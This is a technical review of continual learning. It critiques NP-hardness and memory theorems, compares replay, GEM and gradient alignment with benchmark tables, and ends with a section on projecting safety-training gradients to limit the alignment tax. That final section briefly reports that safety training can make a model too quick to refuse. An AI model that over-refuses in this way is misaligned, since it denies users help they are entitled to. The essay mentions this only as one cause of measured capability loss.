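Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, gave an argument specifically about sequences of tasks. They start with a criterion for whether parameters pass or fail a task, such as having an average loss of at most ε on the task's data. The acceptable set S_t contains all the parameters that pass task t.

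After task t, an optimal learner's parameters must be acceptable for every task so far, so they must lie in the intersection of S_1, …, S_t. The learner may carry any information forward, including stored examples. Knoblauch and colleagues also require it to treat two data sets identically if they have the same acceptable set. This lets them replace each data set with its acceptable set and ignore how the learner trains.

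When a new task arrives, let A be the intersection of the old acceptable sets and B the new task's acceptable set. The learner has to find a point in both. Finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, so the learner's problem is NP-hard whenever this decision is. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the possible acceptable sets include every polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, or every tropical hypersurface, a kind of bent surface described below.

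The theorem's definition of an optimal learner requires it to succeed on every possible sequence of tasks. But if the acceptable sets include every polytope, some pairs do not overlap, and no learner can succeed on both tasks in such a pair. The theorem therefore concerns learners that cannot exist. If every sequence had a common solution, the decision problem would be trivial because the answer would always be yes.

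The argument works if the learner only has to succeed when a common solution exists. We can then run the learner on any sequence of tasks, stop it after its guaranteed running time, and check the parameters it returns. A common solution exists exactly when these parameters pass on every task. If checking is fast, a fast learner would therefore solve the decision problem quickly.

The pass mark in this framework can be set to any value. If it were set at L_k(θ₀) − δ for each old task, passing would mean positive backward transfer, though this is an inference from the framework that Knoblauch and colleagues do not state. The timing of the test would also have to change, because their learner must pass on a task as soon as it has learned it, and a mark below the loss reached at that point can apply only later.

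If the pass mark for each old task is L_k(θ₀) instead, the old tasks' acceptable sets always share θ₀. The problem can then be hard only if the new task also has a pass mark. GEM sets no pass mark for the new task and makes whatever progress the constraints allow, so the theorem does not conflict with its ability to satisfy "do not worsen" at every step.

### Polytopes do not make the problem hard

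To show that even simple models lead to hard problems, Knoblauch and colleagues use linear regression. Parameters θ pass on a task if the prediction for every example is within ε of its target:

−ε ≤ y_i − ⟨θ, x_i⟩ ≤ ε for every example i.

Each example contributes two linear inequalities, each satisfied by the points in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. With enough examples, the acceptable set can be any polytope. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that the continual-learning problem is NP-hard even for this model.

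That conclusion is wrong. Linear programming can find parameters that pass on every task. Given all the tasks' linear inequalities in a single list, it either finds a point that satisfies them all or shows that none exists, in polynomial time.

In the two-parameter model, let ε be 0.1. The old task, with a target of 2 on the input (1, 1), requires θ₁ + θ₂ to lie between 1.9 and 2.1. The new task, with a target of 0 on (1, 0), requires θ₁ to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Linear programming finds a point that satisfies both, such as (0, 2). If the new task instead has a target of 1.6 on (1, 1), then θ₁ + θ₂ must be at least 1.9 and at most 1.7. This contradiction proves that no solution exists.

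Knoblauch and colleagues also consider an upper limit on the average absolute error. Expressing this condition as half-spaces may require a number of inequalities that grows exponentially with the number of examples. Linear programming can avoid this by adding one variable per example for the size of its error. With squared error, the acceptable sets have curved boundaries but are still convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Convex optimization algorithms can find an approximate common point in polynomial time.

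The mistake comes from applying results about a different problem. Knoblauch and colleagues cite two works by Tiwary. Tiwary, in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (2008), proves that it can be NP-hard to describe the whole intersection of two polytopes by listing its corners (vertices) or sides (facets). The corresponding decision problem is whether the intersection differs from a given third polytope, not whether it is empty. The difficulty also depends on how the input describes the polytopes:

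| Description of the two polytopes | Finding one common point | Describing the whole intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Both by their sides | Polynomial | Sides: polynomial |
| Both by their corners | Polynomial | Corners: NP-hard |
| One by its sides, the other by its corners | Polynomial | Corners or sides: NP-hard |

Linear programming can solve every case in the middle column, because a point is in a polytope with known corners exactly when it is a weighted average of those corners. Linear regression is in the first row, since the inequalities come directly from the data and a learner needs only one common point.

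Later papers repeated the claim. Peng and colleagues cite Tiwary for the claim that checking whether solution sets intersect is NP-hard even for simple polytopes. Wołczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, repeat the regression example in an appendix, although they correctly note in the main text that restricting the acceptable sets to convex polytopes would be enough to avoid NP-hard intersections.

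### Easy tasks that are hard to satisfy together

The part of the theorem about tropical hypersurfaces relies on a result about the right problem. A tropical hypersurface is the set of points where at least two of several linear functions of the parameters tie for the smallest value. For the functions θ₁, θ₂ and 0, it consists of three rays that meet at the origin.

Theobald, in *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* (2006), proves that deciding whether a list of tropical hypersurfaces has a common point is NP-complete. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of hypersurfaces, so the problem becomes hard only as the number of tasks grows.

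The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "y₁ is true, or y₂ is true, or y₃ is false". One group of hypersurfaces restricts every coordinate to 0 or 1, and another represents the clauses.

Knoblauch and colleagues do not give a learning problem with acceptable sets of this shape. But much the same encoding works with simple losses, and it applies directly to improvement. Suppose that a model has parameters θ₁, …, θ_n, all currently 0.5, and one more parameter, z, which is 1. For each variable there is an old task with the loss

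16θ_i²(1 − θ_i)²,

and for each clause there is an old task whose loss, for the clause above, is

max(0, 1 − θ₁ − θ₂ − (1 − θ₃)) + z².

Every old loss currently equals 1. Each is easy to reduce to zero alone, by setting θ_i to 0 or 1 in a variable's task or z to 0 in a clause's task. All of them can fall by 1 together only if every θ_i is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Deciding whether such an improvement exists therefore solves 3-SAT. Requiring each loss to fall by 0.7 is equally hard, because each θ_i must then be so close to 0 or 1 that rounding gives a valid solution.

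A small improvement is easy to find in the same example. Setting every θ_i to 0.4 and z to 0 lowers every old loss by more than 0.07, whatever the clauses are. The one-step test does not detect this improvement because the gradients of the variables' losses are zero at 0.5. So the difficulty depends on the size of the improvement as well as on the tasks.

NP-hardness no longer suggests exponential running time, because in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation"). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT requires exponential time. The new algorithm offers no practical speedup yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

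### Assuming a shared solution

Peng and colleagues assume that the tasks share a solution, so they don't address whether one exists. Under this assumption, minimizing any weighted sum of the losses with positive weights also minimizes each individual loss. The weights therefore don't change the set of solutions, and joint training has the same goal as ideal continual learning.

Peng and colleagues write that the assumption "sidesteps the curse of the NP-hardness", but it only guarantees that a solution exists. The learner still has to find it, and the result for two ReLUs shows that this can be NP-hard even when a perfect solution exists. The assumption does lead to a practical algorithm for linear regression, but finding a solution there was already easy without it. Peng and colleagues also say that their ideal learner is not currently realizable in general, because it must compute and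 keep the full set of solutions.

When data are limited, there may also be no parameters that exactly minimize every task's training loss, even if the tasks share a solution for their underlying distributions. Peng and colleagues therefore study a relaxed learner, which allows each old training loss to exceed its minimum by a small margin. They prove that if the parameter values are bounded and the losses do not change too abruptly, a suitable margin makes the constraints satisfiable with high probability. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m for m examples, but it grows with the number of parameters. When there are fewer examples than parameters, as is common in neural networks, the margin may be too large to be useful.

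### Restricting each parameter to an interval

Wołczyk and colleagues choose regions that are easy to intersect. Their method, InterContiNet, gives each parameter an interval of allowed values, and these intervals form a box (a hyperrectangle) in parameter space. Intersecting two boxes only requires taking the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for each parameter.

After each task, the method finds a box in which the network performs acceptably on that task and keeps later training inside it. It cannot test every point in the box, so it uses interval arithmetic to calculate the range of values that each layer could produce. For example, if θ₁ and θ₂ both lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the prediction θ₁ + θ₂ lies between 1.9 and 2.1. For a classifier, the method combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others. The resulting loss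 is at least as high as the loss anywhere in the box.

For each task, the method first trains the centers of the intervals in the ordinary way. It then sets each interval as wide as the previous box allows and shrinks the intervals until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the accuracy at the centers. If the accuracy at the centers is 95.3% and the fraction is 95%, accuracy on the task's training examples should never fall below about 90.5%. Each new box lies inside the previous one, so this guarantee still holds after training on all later tasks. The method stores only two numbers per parameter, however many tasks there are.

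The box can exclude good solutions. In the two-parameter example with ε = 0.1, the acceptable set for the old task is a diagonal strip that includes both (1, 1) and (0, 2). If training on the old task ends at (1, 1), the largest square box centered there that fits within the strip keeps both parameters between 0.95 and 1.05. The new task requires θ₁ to be near 0, so (0, 2) solves both tasks, but the learner can no longer reach it because it lies outside the box. Intersecting boxes is easy partly because the method discards the rest of the acceptable set.

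Wołczyk and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each divided into five tasks of two classes. In the easiest setting, the network received a task label with each test image. In another, it only had to say whether the image belonged to the first or second class of its pair, without a task label. In the hardest, it had to choose among all ten classes. LwF is a distillation method that trains the network to keep its earlier outputs on the new task's inputs. The table gives final average accuracy in percent:

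| Data and setting | No protection | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task label | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, first or second class | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, all ten classes | 19.0 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task label | 64.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, first or second class | 69.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
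| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

The chosen fraction was 80% or 90% on MNIST, which made the guarantee strong, but only 10% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing between two classes is right half the time, so a guarantee of at most 10% accuracy offers no real protection.

On MNIST with ten classes, the guarantee kept accuracy on old tasks high but limited how much the network could learn from new ones. The guaranteed fraction was 80%, and a network can learn to separate the first two digits almost perfectly. If the guarantee carried over to test images, accuracy stayed at about 80% on the first task and averaged at most about 31% on the other four.

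Wołczyk and colleagues describe their approach as reducing an NP-hard problem to a polynomial one. The reduction holds for intersecting the regions, but the method does not guarantee that the box contains good parameters for the new task or that training will find them. It avoids the hard problem by guaranteeing nothing about new learning, much as GEM does. The researchers acknowledge that the box could eventually shrink until no learning is possible, and that the method cannot handle batch normalization.

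### What perfect memory means

For their second theorem, Knoblauch and colleagues group together parameters that would pass exactly the same tasks, out of all possible tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one member of every group that the tasks so far have not ruled out. They prove that an optimal learner must have perfect memory if future tasks can single out any group and the way the learner stores information meets some conditions. Without perfect memory, the learner could lose track of an acceptable group, and a later task may accept only that group.

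The proof contains an error in how it forms the groups. Knoblauch and colleagues define the group of θ as the intersection of all acceptable sets that contain θ, and state that different groups never overlap. Suppose a model has one parameter and two possible tasks, whose acceptable sets are the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. The group of 0.5 is then the interval from 0 to 2, and the group of 1.5 is the interval from 1 to 2, so they overlap. Grouping parameter values only when they belong to exactly the same acceptable sets would fix the definition. The error does not affect the main example, in which every group is a single point.

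That example works only if the learner must detect when no common solution exists. If a common solution is guaranteed to exist and a later task has only one solution, the learner can return that solution without remembering anything. It needs memory when the later task has several solutions and only some of them also solve the old tasks. Peng and colleagues' argument that a learner must retain the whole set of old solutions covers this case.

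Perfect memory does not always require keeping all the old data. In linear regression with a shared solution, a learner with n parameters needs to store at most about n² numbers. The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss from slightly imperfect memory. Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay generally worked better than penalty methods in earlier comparisons. This is plausible, since stored examples preserve information about the shape of the old acceptable sets. But LwF, which stores no old examples, nearly matched joint training on CIFAR-10 with task labels, so the theorem is a poor guide to which methods will work in practice.

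### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) measures the required memory in bits. The learner classifies inputs as 0 or 1, may draw unlimited examples from each task while training on it, and aims for an error of at most ε on every task. The paper assumes that one classifier from a known class of classifiers fits all the tasks perfectly.

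Let k be the number of tasks, b the number of bits needed to write down one input and d the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the class of classifiers is. For a suitably chosen class, a learner that sees the tasks once needs memory of at least a constant times

kdb/ε bits.

This is roughly the space needed to store a training set for every task. Storing one classifier from the class takes only about db bits. With 20 tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 2,000, so the learner needs about 2,000 times as much memory during training as the final classifier occupies, up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues note that Knoblauch and colleagues' argument gives only the smaller bound, proportional to db, which does not grow with the number of tasks.

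The simplest version of the proof shows what the extra memory is used for. It divides the possible inputs into k blocks, each with d columns of many points. Each classifier in the class selects one block. Inside that block, it assigns the label 1 to exactly one point per column and 0 to the rest. It assigns 1 to every point outside the block.

In each of the first k tasks, the learner sees the special points of a different block, all labeled 1. A learner that always answers 1 makes no mistakes on these tasks. In the final task, the learner sees many of the other points from one block, labeled 0, which reveals that the correct classifier has selected that block. The learner now has to separate that block's special points from its other points. It saw the special points only once, before it could know which block would matter, so it must have remembered something about all kd of them. The only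 alternative is to remember which points were labeled 0 in the final task, and the columns are long enough that this takes as much memory.

The full proof replaces the special points with lines on a grid, which adds the factor b. The proof places no limit on computation, so the bound would hold even if P equaled NP. The bound also applies to improper learners, which may return any classifier. This matters for neural networks because they are not restricted to a small class chosen in advance.

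The learner's memory includes everything it carries from one task to the next, even the network's weights, so a very large network may have enough memory without storing any examples. Also, the bound is for a class of classifiers designed to be difficult. Some problems, such as linear regression with a shared solution, need no additional memory after a certain number of tasks.

Returning to old tasks can greatly reduce the requirement. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes over the whole sequence and uses about

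(k/ε)^(2/c) · db

bits, apart from logarithmic factors. On each pass, it trains a simple classifier and then gives more weight to the examples that the classifier got wrong. The final answer is a majority vote among the classifiers. The algorithm does not store the weights of individual examples. When it returns to a task, it draws new examples and uses the earlier classifiers to decide which ones to keep.

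For 20 tasks and an error of 1%, the formula gives the following memory requirements:

| Passes over the sequence | Memory, as a multiple of db |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 8 | 6.7 |
| 31 | 1.6 |

The majority vote is essential to this saving because it lets the learner return a classifier from outside the original class. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, a learner restricted to the original class needs roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits of memory if it makes c passes. It can reduce its memory to about db only if the number of passes grows as a power of k/ε, whereas the voting algorithm needs a number of passes proportional to log(k/ε).

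Many-pass learning needs access to the old tasks, which sequential learners often lack, though Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot or a self-driving car may meet similar environments repeatedly. They also see the result as support for replay. But replay does not give the same memory saving as the algorithm, because the algorithm can draw new examples from every task on each pass, while stored replay examples take up memory.

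## Replay and gradient alignment in language-model pretraining

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) uses stored examples only to restrict the direction of each training step, while replay trains on them directly, which takes less computation. The extra computation is therefore worthwhile only if constraints protect old tasks better than replay does with the same memory, and in most direct comparisons they do not. However, a model trained with replay can memorize a small set of stored examples, and its performance on old tasks often drops for a while after each switch to a new one. Gradient alignment is a softer alternative to constraints that trains a model so that its gradients on different examples agree more often. Researchers have combined it with replay in language models with up to six billion parameters.

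### Does replay overfit a small memory?

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected replay because they thought it would "obviously" overfit the stored examples, but their experiments did not include plain replay. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, tested it with as little as one stored example per class. Each step used ten new examples and ten stored ones, and the network saw each new example once. The table gives final average accuracy in percent for A-GEM, which constrains only the average old gradient, and for a version of replay that stores equally many examples of each class:

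| Method | Stored per class | Permuted digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 53.5 | 40.6 | 34.7 | 55.7 |
| A-GEM | 1 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 48.2 | 62.1 |
| Replay | 1 | 70.2 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 65.0 |
| A-GEM | 10 to 15 | 66.0 | 63.1 | 54.0 | 62.5 |
| Replay | 10 to 15 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 55.9 | 75.5 |

Replay was clearly better than A-GEM on digits and birds. On the other two collections its lead was within the variation between runs, although choosing the stored examples at random from everything seen so far raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.5% with the larger memory. Replay also took about half as long as A-GEM on CIFAR-100 (116 seconds against 230).

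To see how replay could generalize from so few examples, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on upright digits and then on rotated ones, storing one upright example of each digit. Training on those ten examples alone cut test accuracy on upright digits from 85% to 40%. Training on them together with the new task gave very different results, depending on how similar the tasks were. The table gives accuracy on the ten stored examples, followed by test accuracy on upright digits:

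| Rotation of the new task | New examples seen | Replay | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1,000 | 100%, 86.2% | 86.6%, 82.5% |
| 10° | 20,000 | 100%, 91.6% | 100%, 91.5% |
| 90° | 1,000 | 100%, 69.4% | 73.3%, 52.1% |
| 90° | 20,000 | 100%, 33.4% | 100%, 33.0% |

With replay, the network memorized the stored examples every time. This did no harm when the tasks were similar, because the new data kept the network from fitting only those ten images. When the tasks were dissimilar, replay protected the old task at first, but the benefit disappeared with longer training. With A-GEM, the network also memorized the stored examples perfectly and had the same poor test accuracy. GEM had also overfitted its memory in the earlier comparison with A-GEM on CIFAR-100. So Lopez-Paz and Ranzato were right that replay overfits a small memory, but constraints do not avoid the problem.

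In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) examined where replay leaves a model's parameters. Along a straight line from the solution for the first task to the solution after later tasks, the first task's loss rose steadily, with no barrier in between. The parameters had therefore stayed in the same low-loss region but moved to its edge, where the loss was still zero on stored examples but had risen sharply on the first task's other data.

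They attribute this to the size of the gradients. At the start of a new task, the stored examples have almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient, so the new examples determine the direction of the step. The parameters move toward the new task's solution until the old loss has risen enough for the two gradients to balance. By then, a small memory may no longer represent the old task well.

Verwimp and colleagues tested adding between 1 and 20 updates on the memory alone after each task, to move the parameters back from the edge. The number of updates depended on the data and the memory size. With 100 stored examples in total, average accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on digits and from 25.7% to 29.8% on miniImageNet. With 1,000 examples, the gains were only 1.6 and 0.8 points, and on CIFAR-10 they were never clearly larger than the variation between runs. These gains are consistent with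 the fall to 40% in the rotated-digit experiment if a few updates on the memory help but many do harm.

Verwimp and colleagues also suggest why replay often beats GEM. Replay can let the loss on stored examples rise slightly when the loss on new data falls by more, so it can explore more of the low-loss region. GEM doesn't allow any such rise, which may make it depend more on the particular examples in memory.

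Peng and colleagues prove that replay's total expected loss across tasks is, with high probability, close to the lowest possible total. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√s, where s is the number of stored examples per task. The proof assumes that the tasks share a solution, that parameter values are bounded, and that losses do not change too abruptly. Because the bound covers only the total, a single task could account for the whole error. The bound is also too loose to explain why storing one example per class helps a large network.

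### Rewarding agreement between gradients

A constraint takes the current gradients as given and changes the step. Gradient alignment instead moves the parameters toward places where the gradients conflict less. Riemer and colleagues built this into Meta-Experience Replay (MER), which adds a reward for positive inner products to the replay loss:

Σ L_i − c Σ ⟨g_i, g_j⟩,

where the second sum runs over pairs of batches or examples and c sets the strength of the reward. MER gives no guarantee for any old task, because a large enough fall in the losses can outweigh a negative inner product. But it can favor improvement on old tasks without requiring it, so it never faces an impossible condition.

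Computing the gradient of this reward directly would require second derivatives. MER avoids this with Reptile, an algorithm from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018). Reptile trains normally for k steps and then moves only a fraction ε of the way from the starting point to the end point:

θ ← θ_start + ε(θ_end − θ_start).

To see why this favors agreement, take two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂ at the starting point. After a step of size η on the first batch, the second batch's gradient is approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The two steps together move the parameters by

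−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. The average over both orders is

−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂).

The sum H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ is the gradient of ⟨g₁, g₂⟩, so on average the two steps act like a single step of size η on the loss L₁ + L₂ − (η/2)⟨g₁, g₂⟩. Because MER mixes old and new examples, some pairs match an old example with a new one.

In the two-parameter model at (1, 0.8), the old gradient is (−0.2, −0.2) and the new one is (1, 0). With η = 0.1, one step on the sum of the losses moves the parameters by (−0.08, 0.02). Two separate steps, one on each loss, move them by (−0.076, 0.025) when averaged over the two possible orders. The difference, (0.004, 0.005), makes the inner product of the gradients slightly less negative, at −0.232 after the separate steps instead of −0.239 after the single step. It also raises θ₂, which must increase to reach the tasks'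 shared solution, (0, 2).

Ordinary training also takes separate steps, so it contains the same alignment term. Reptile makes that term larger relative to the distance the weights move. With ε = 0.1, Reptile keeps a tenth of the total movement, including a tenth of the alignment term. Ordinary training with a step size ten times smaller would move the weights about as far, but its alignment term would be a hundred times smaller because the term is proportional to η².

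Early results for MER were mixed. In Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison, it slightly outperformed replay on permuted digits with larger memories. With one example per class in memory, it was less accurate than replay on CIFAR-100 (49.7% against 56.2%) and took more than six times as long.

### Pretraining on one language after another

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) tested a less compute-intensive version of MER on pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict general text. They trained Llama-type models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of English, then 100 billion of French and then 100 billion of German. The models had 99 million, 560 million, 1.1 billion and 5.7 billion parameters. One series of runs with the 1.1-billion-parameter model continued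 with Arabic and Japanese.

Replayed text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch. The replay buffer was stored on disk with no fixed size limit, so there was little risk of the model memorizing a handful of examples. In the runs with Reptile, the model trained for 500 batches and then kept only a tenth of the resulting change in its weights. Reptile adds almost no computation, whereas a GEM constraint would need a separate gradient for each old language at every step.

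Abbes and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text in each language just after training on it and again at the end of the sequence. Each cell of the table gives the final loss averaged over the three languages, followed by the average rise in the English and French losses since the model finished learning them. The averages and rises follow from the published losses for each language (the published average for the 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay and Reptile, 2.24, does not match its own row):

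| Training | 99M | 560M | 1.1B | 5.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.23, +0.65 | 2.90, +0.55 | 2.50, +0.45 | 1.47, +0.15 |
| Reptile | 2.95, +0.48 | 2.78, +0.55 | 2.37, +0.21 | 1.33, +0.21 |
| 25% replay | 2.86, +0.51 | 2.40, +0.37 | 2.29, +0.23 | 1.08, +0.13 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 2.80, +0.51 | 2.35, +0.43 | 2.18, +0.14 | 0.91, +0.17 |
| 50% replay | 2.65, +0.33 | 2.29, +0.35 | 2.08, +0.13 | 0.97, +0.15 |
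| 50% replay and Reptile | 2.48, +0.41 | 1.90, +0.33 | 1.99, +0.30 | 0.86, +0.15 |

More replay lowered the final loss at every model size, and so did adding Reptile. But every model still ended with a higher loss on both English and French than it had just after learning them, so the two methods only reduced forgetting.

Replay clearly reduced that decline in the three smaller models, but the decline in the largest was about the same with or without it. Adding Reptile made the decline smaller in four of the table's 12 comparisons, larger in five and no different in three. Abbes and colleagues report that 50% replay with Reptile forgot least at every model size. They measure forgetting from the best earlier loss, which may differ from the loss just after learning. Even so, their claim is hard to reconcile with the results for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, where the average rise in loss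 was 0.13 with 50% replay alone and 0.30 with Reptile added.

Most of the benefit of replay and Reptile appeared before any forgetting could occur. In the 560-million-parameter model, the final English loss was 4.20 without either method and 2.90 with Reptile and 50% replay. Of this 1.30 difference, 0.95 was already present when English training ended, before the model had seen any French. In the published algorithm, the buffer also holds examples of the current language, so replay during the English phase is extra training on English. A fair test of retention would start every method from the same English model.

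The results also don't establish whether Reptile works by aligning gradients, since Abbes and colleagues report no inner products between gradients. The derivation above assumes plain gradient steps that stay close to the starting point, and 500 AdamW steps may not meet that assumption. Keeping only a tenth of each movement could also reduce forgetting simply by limiting how far the parameters move. That would not explain why Reptile usually lowered the loss on newly learned languages as well, but averaging out noise in the parameters might.

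In the five-language runs, Abbes and colleagues report "negative forgetting" for heavy replay with Reptile and suggest that it may reflect backward transfer. This is the study's only evidence that old languages improved, and it is weak because the paper's two definitions of forgetting conflict. Under the written definition, a negative value means that the language improved. But the printed formula subtracts the current loss from the best earlier loss, so a negative value would mean that the language got worse.

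On three English tests of common sense and medical question answering, the largest model averaged 69.3% with neither method, 75.6% with 25% replay, 76.8% with both replay and Reptile, and 76.0% with joint training. The study doesn't report variation between runs, so the 0.8-point lead of replay with Reptile over joint training may be due to chance.

### More replay or a larger model

Replay requires extra computation because the model processes old text along with the new. For each new token, 25% replay multiplies the computation by 1.33 and 50% replay doubles it. A developer could use the same computation to train a larger model without replay.

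At small sizes, replay was a better use of computation than adding parameters. The 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay needed about as much computation per new token as the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay, and it reached a lower final loss (2.29 against 2.50). It would also need about half as much computation to run after training.

Abbes and colleagues fitted curves of loss against computation for each method. They conclude that adding 25% replay is a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but that going from 25% to 50% is not. The 1.1-billion-parameter model with 50% replay uses as much computation per new token as a 1.65-billion-parameter model with 25% replay, and the larger model has lower loss on the fitted curves. Each curve was fitted to only four model sizes, and the extra training on the current language also affects this comparison.

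The study did not include GEM or A-GEM, so it does not show whether adding gradient constraints to replay would help in pretraining. The controlled tests of that combination used much smaller image networks.

### The temporary drop after a task switch

Most experiments measure accuracy on old tasks only after training on a new task has finished. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) measured it throughout training and found that it often falls sharply just after the switch to a new task and then recovers. The paper calls this drop the stability gap. GEM had a significantly larger gap than replay, even though its constraints are meant to stop losses on old tasks from rising at any step.

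The earlier two-parameter example that starts from an exact solution to the old task suggests why. GEM's constraint had no effect on the first step, and later steps never undid the damage. Replay would eventually bring the old loss back to zero.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the same drop when the network trained on all the old data along with the new, so a bigger or better memory cannot remove it. They argue that the path training takes causes the drop, and that a better path probably exists because earlier work found low-loss straight lines between a solution for one task and a joint solution.

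*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence from reinforcement learning agents. Performance dropped sharply after at least one task switch for all four algorithms tested, even when they kept their replay buffers and optimizer states. For two of the four, performance on the first task fell during training on the next task but stayed high along the straight line between the parameters before and after that training.

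The drop can occur even without conflict between tasks. *Chunking* (2023) split data from a single distribution into chunks and trained on one chunk after another. Test accuracy fell suddenly at the start of new chunks in all but one of the paper's plots. The study suggests that unusually large updates at the start of each chunk erase earlier learning.

### Projecting the replay gradient

Hess and colleagues tested whether projection could remove the drop. GEM normally projects the gradient of the new task alone. They projected the replay gradient instead, which on the t-th task is

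g_replay = (1/t)g + (1 − 1/t)g_old.

They fixed the design and hypotheses before running the experiments. The memory held 100 examples per class, and for the digit and five-task CIFAR-100 sequences it held that many from each task. The network had to choose among all the classes without a task label. The table gives results for the version with several passes through the data, averaged over five runs. The first number is the lowest accuracy on old tasks during later training, averaged over tasks, and the second is final average accuracy, both in percent:

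| Training | Rotated digits, 3 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 83.1, 91.9 | 33.2, 48.6 | 12.4, 22.8 | 8.6, 16.9 |
| Replay with A-GEM | 82.5, 91.8 | 34.0, 48.6 | 12.1, 22.4 | 8.3, 16.9 |
| Replay with GEM | 84.1, 93.7 | 7.2, 23.9 | 0.0, 7.1 | 0.0, 4.7 |
| All old data | 86.7, 97.5 | 42.9, 52.4 | 22.5, 32.2 | 16.5, 28.1 |
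| All old data with GEM | 87.5, 97.8 | 42.2, 52.6 | 2.8, 16.5 | 0.0, 3.3 |

A-GEM's projection made almost no difference. The algebra suggests why. The inner product of the replay gradient with g_old is negative only if

⟨g, g_old⟩ < −(t − 1)‖g_old‖².

Replay updates already include the gradient from old tasks, so they usually satisfy the constraint. As the number of tasks grows, the new task's gradient must conflict more strongly with the old gradient to violate it. In the single-pass version of the five-task CIFAR-100 experiment, A-GEM never changed a step.

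GEM's separate constraints helped slightly on rotated digits but caused training to collapse on the photographs when combined with ordinary replay. Even with all the old data available, they seriously hurt performance on the two longer sequences. The comparison uses the learning rate that worked best without projection, which may have disadvantaged GEM. In a timing test, GEM took 252 seconds and replay took 59. Adding A-GEM to two stronger replay methods also brought no consistent gain.

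Other remedies make the transition less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) changes the loss gradually at a task switch. When an example from the current task enters the replay buffer, its weight moves step by step from the weight for new data to the weight for replayed data. This substantially reduced the drop compared with an abrupt switch. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) changes the optimizer instead, which reduced the drop under both joint training and partial replay. But the standard optimizer, Adam, still performed better overall on a CIFAR-100 sequence with partial replay.

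## Projecting safety-training gradients to preserve a model's abilities

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the model's score on tests of general ability before safety training minus its score afterwards. They treat safety training as a new task and general ability as an old one, so part of the tax counts as forgetting. They acknowledge that the tax can also have other causes, such as the model becoming too quick to refuse.

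Image benchmarks have a fixed data set for each old task, but no data set defines general ability. The type of loss can also change between stages of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Two gradients stand for general ability

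The method, OGPSA, is orthogonal projection with gradients that it recomputes during training:

1. Choose 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones.
2. Compute the average loss gradient on a batch from each set at the current parameters.
3. At every training step, project the safety gradient to remove its components in the space that these two gradients span.
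4. Recompute the two gradients every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 steps in DPO.

The projection works the same way in supervised training and DPO because it uses only the gradient, whichever loss produced it. Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, with three passes for supervised training and one for DPO. Supervised training therefore took about 234 steps and computed the protected directions about 8 times, while DPO took about 78 steps and computed them about 16 times.

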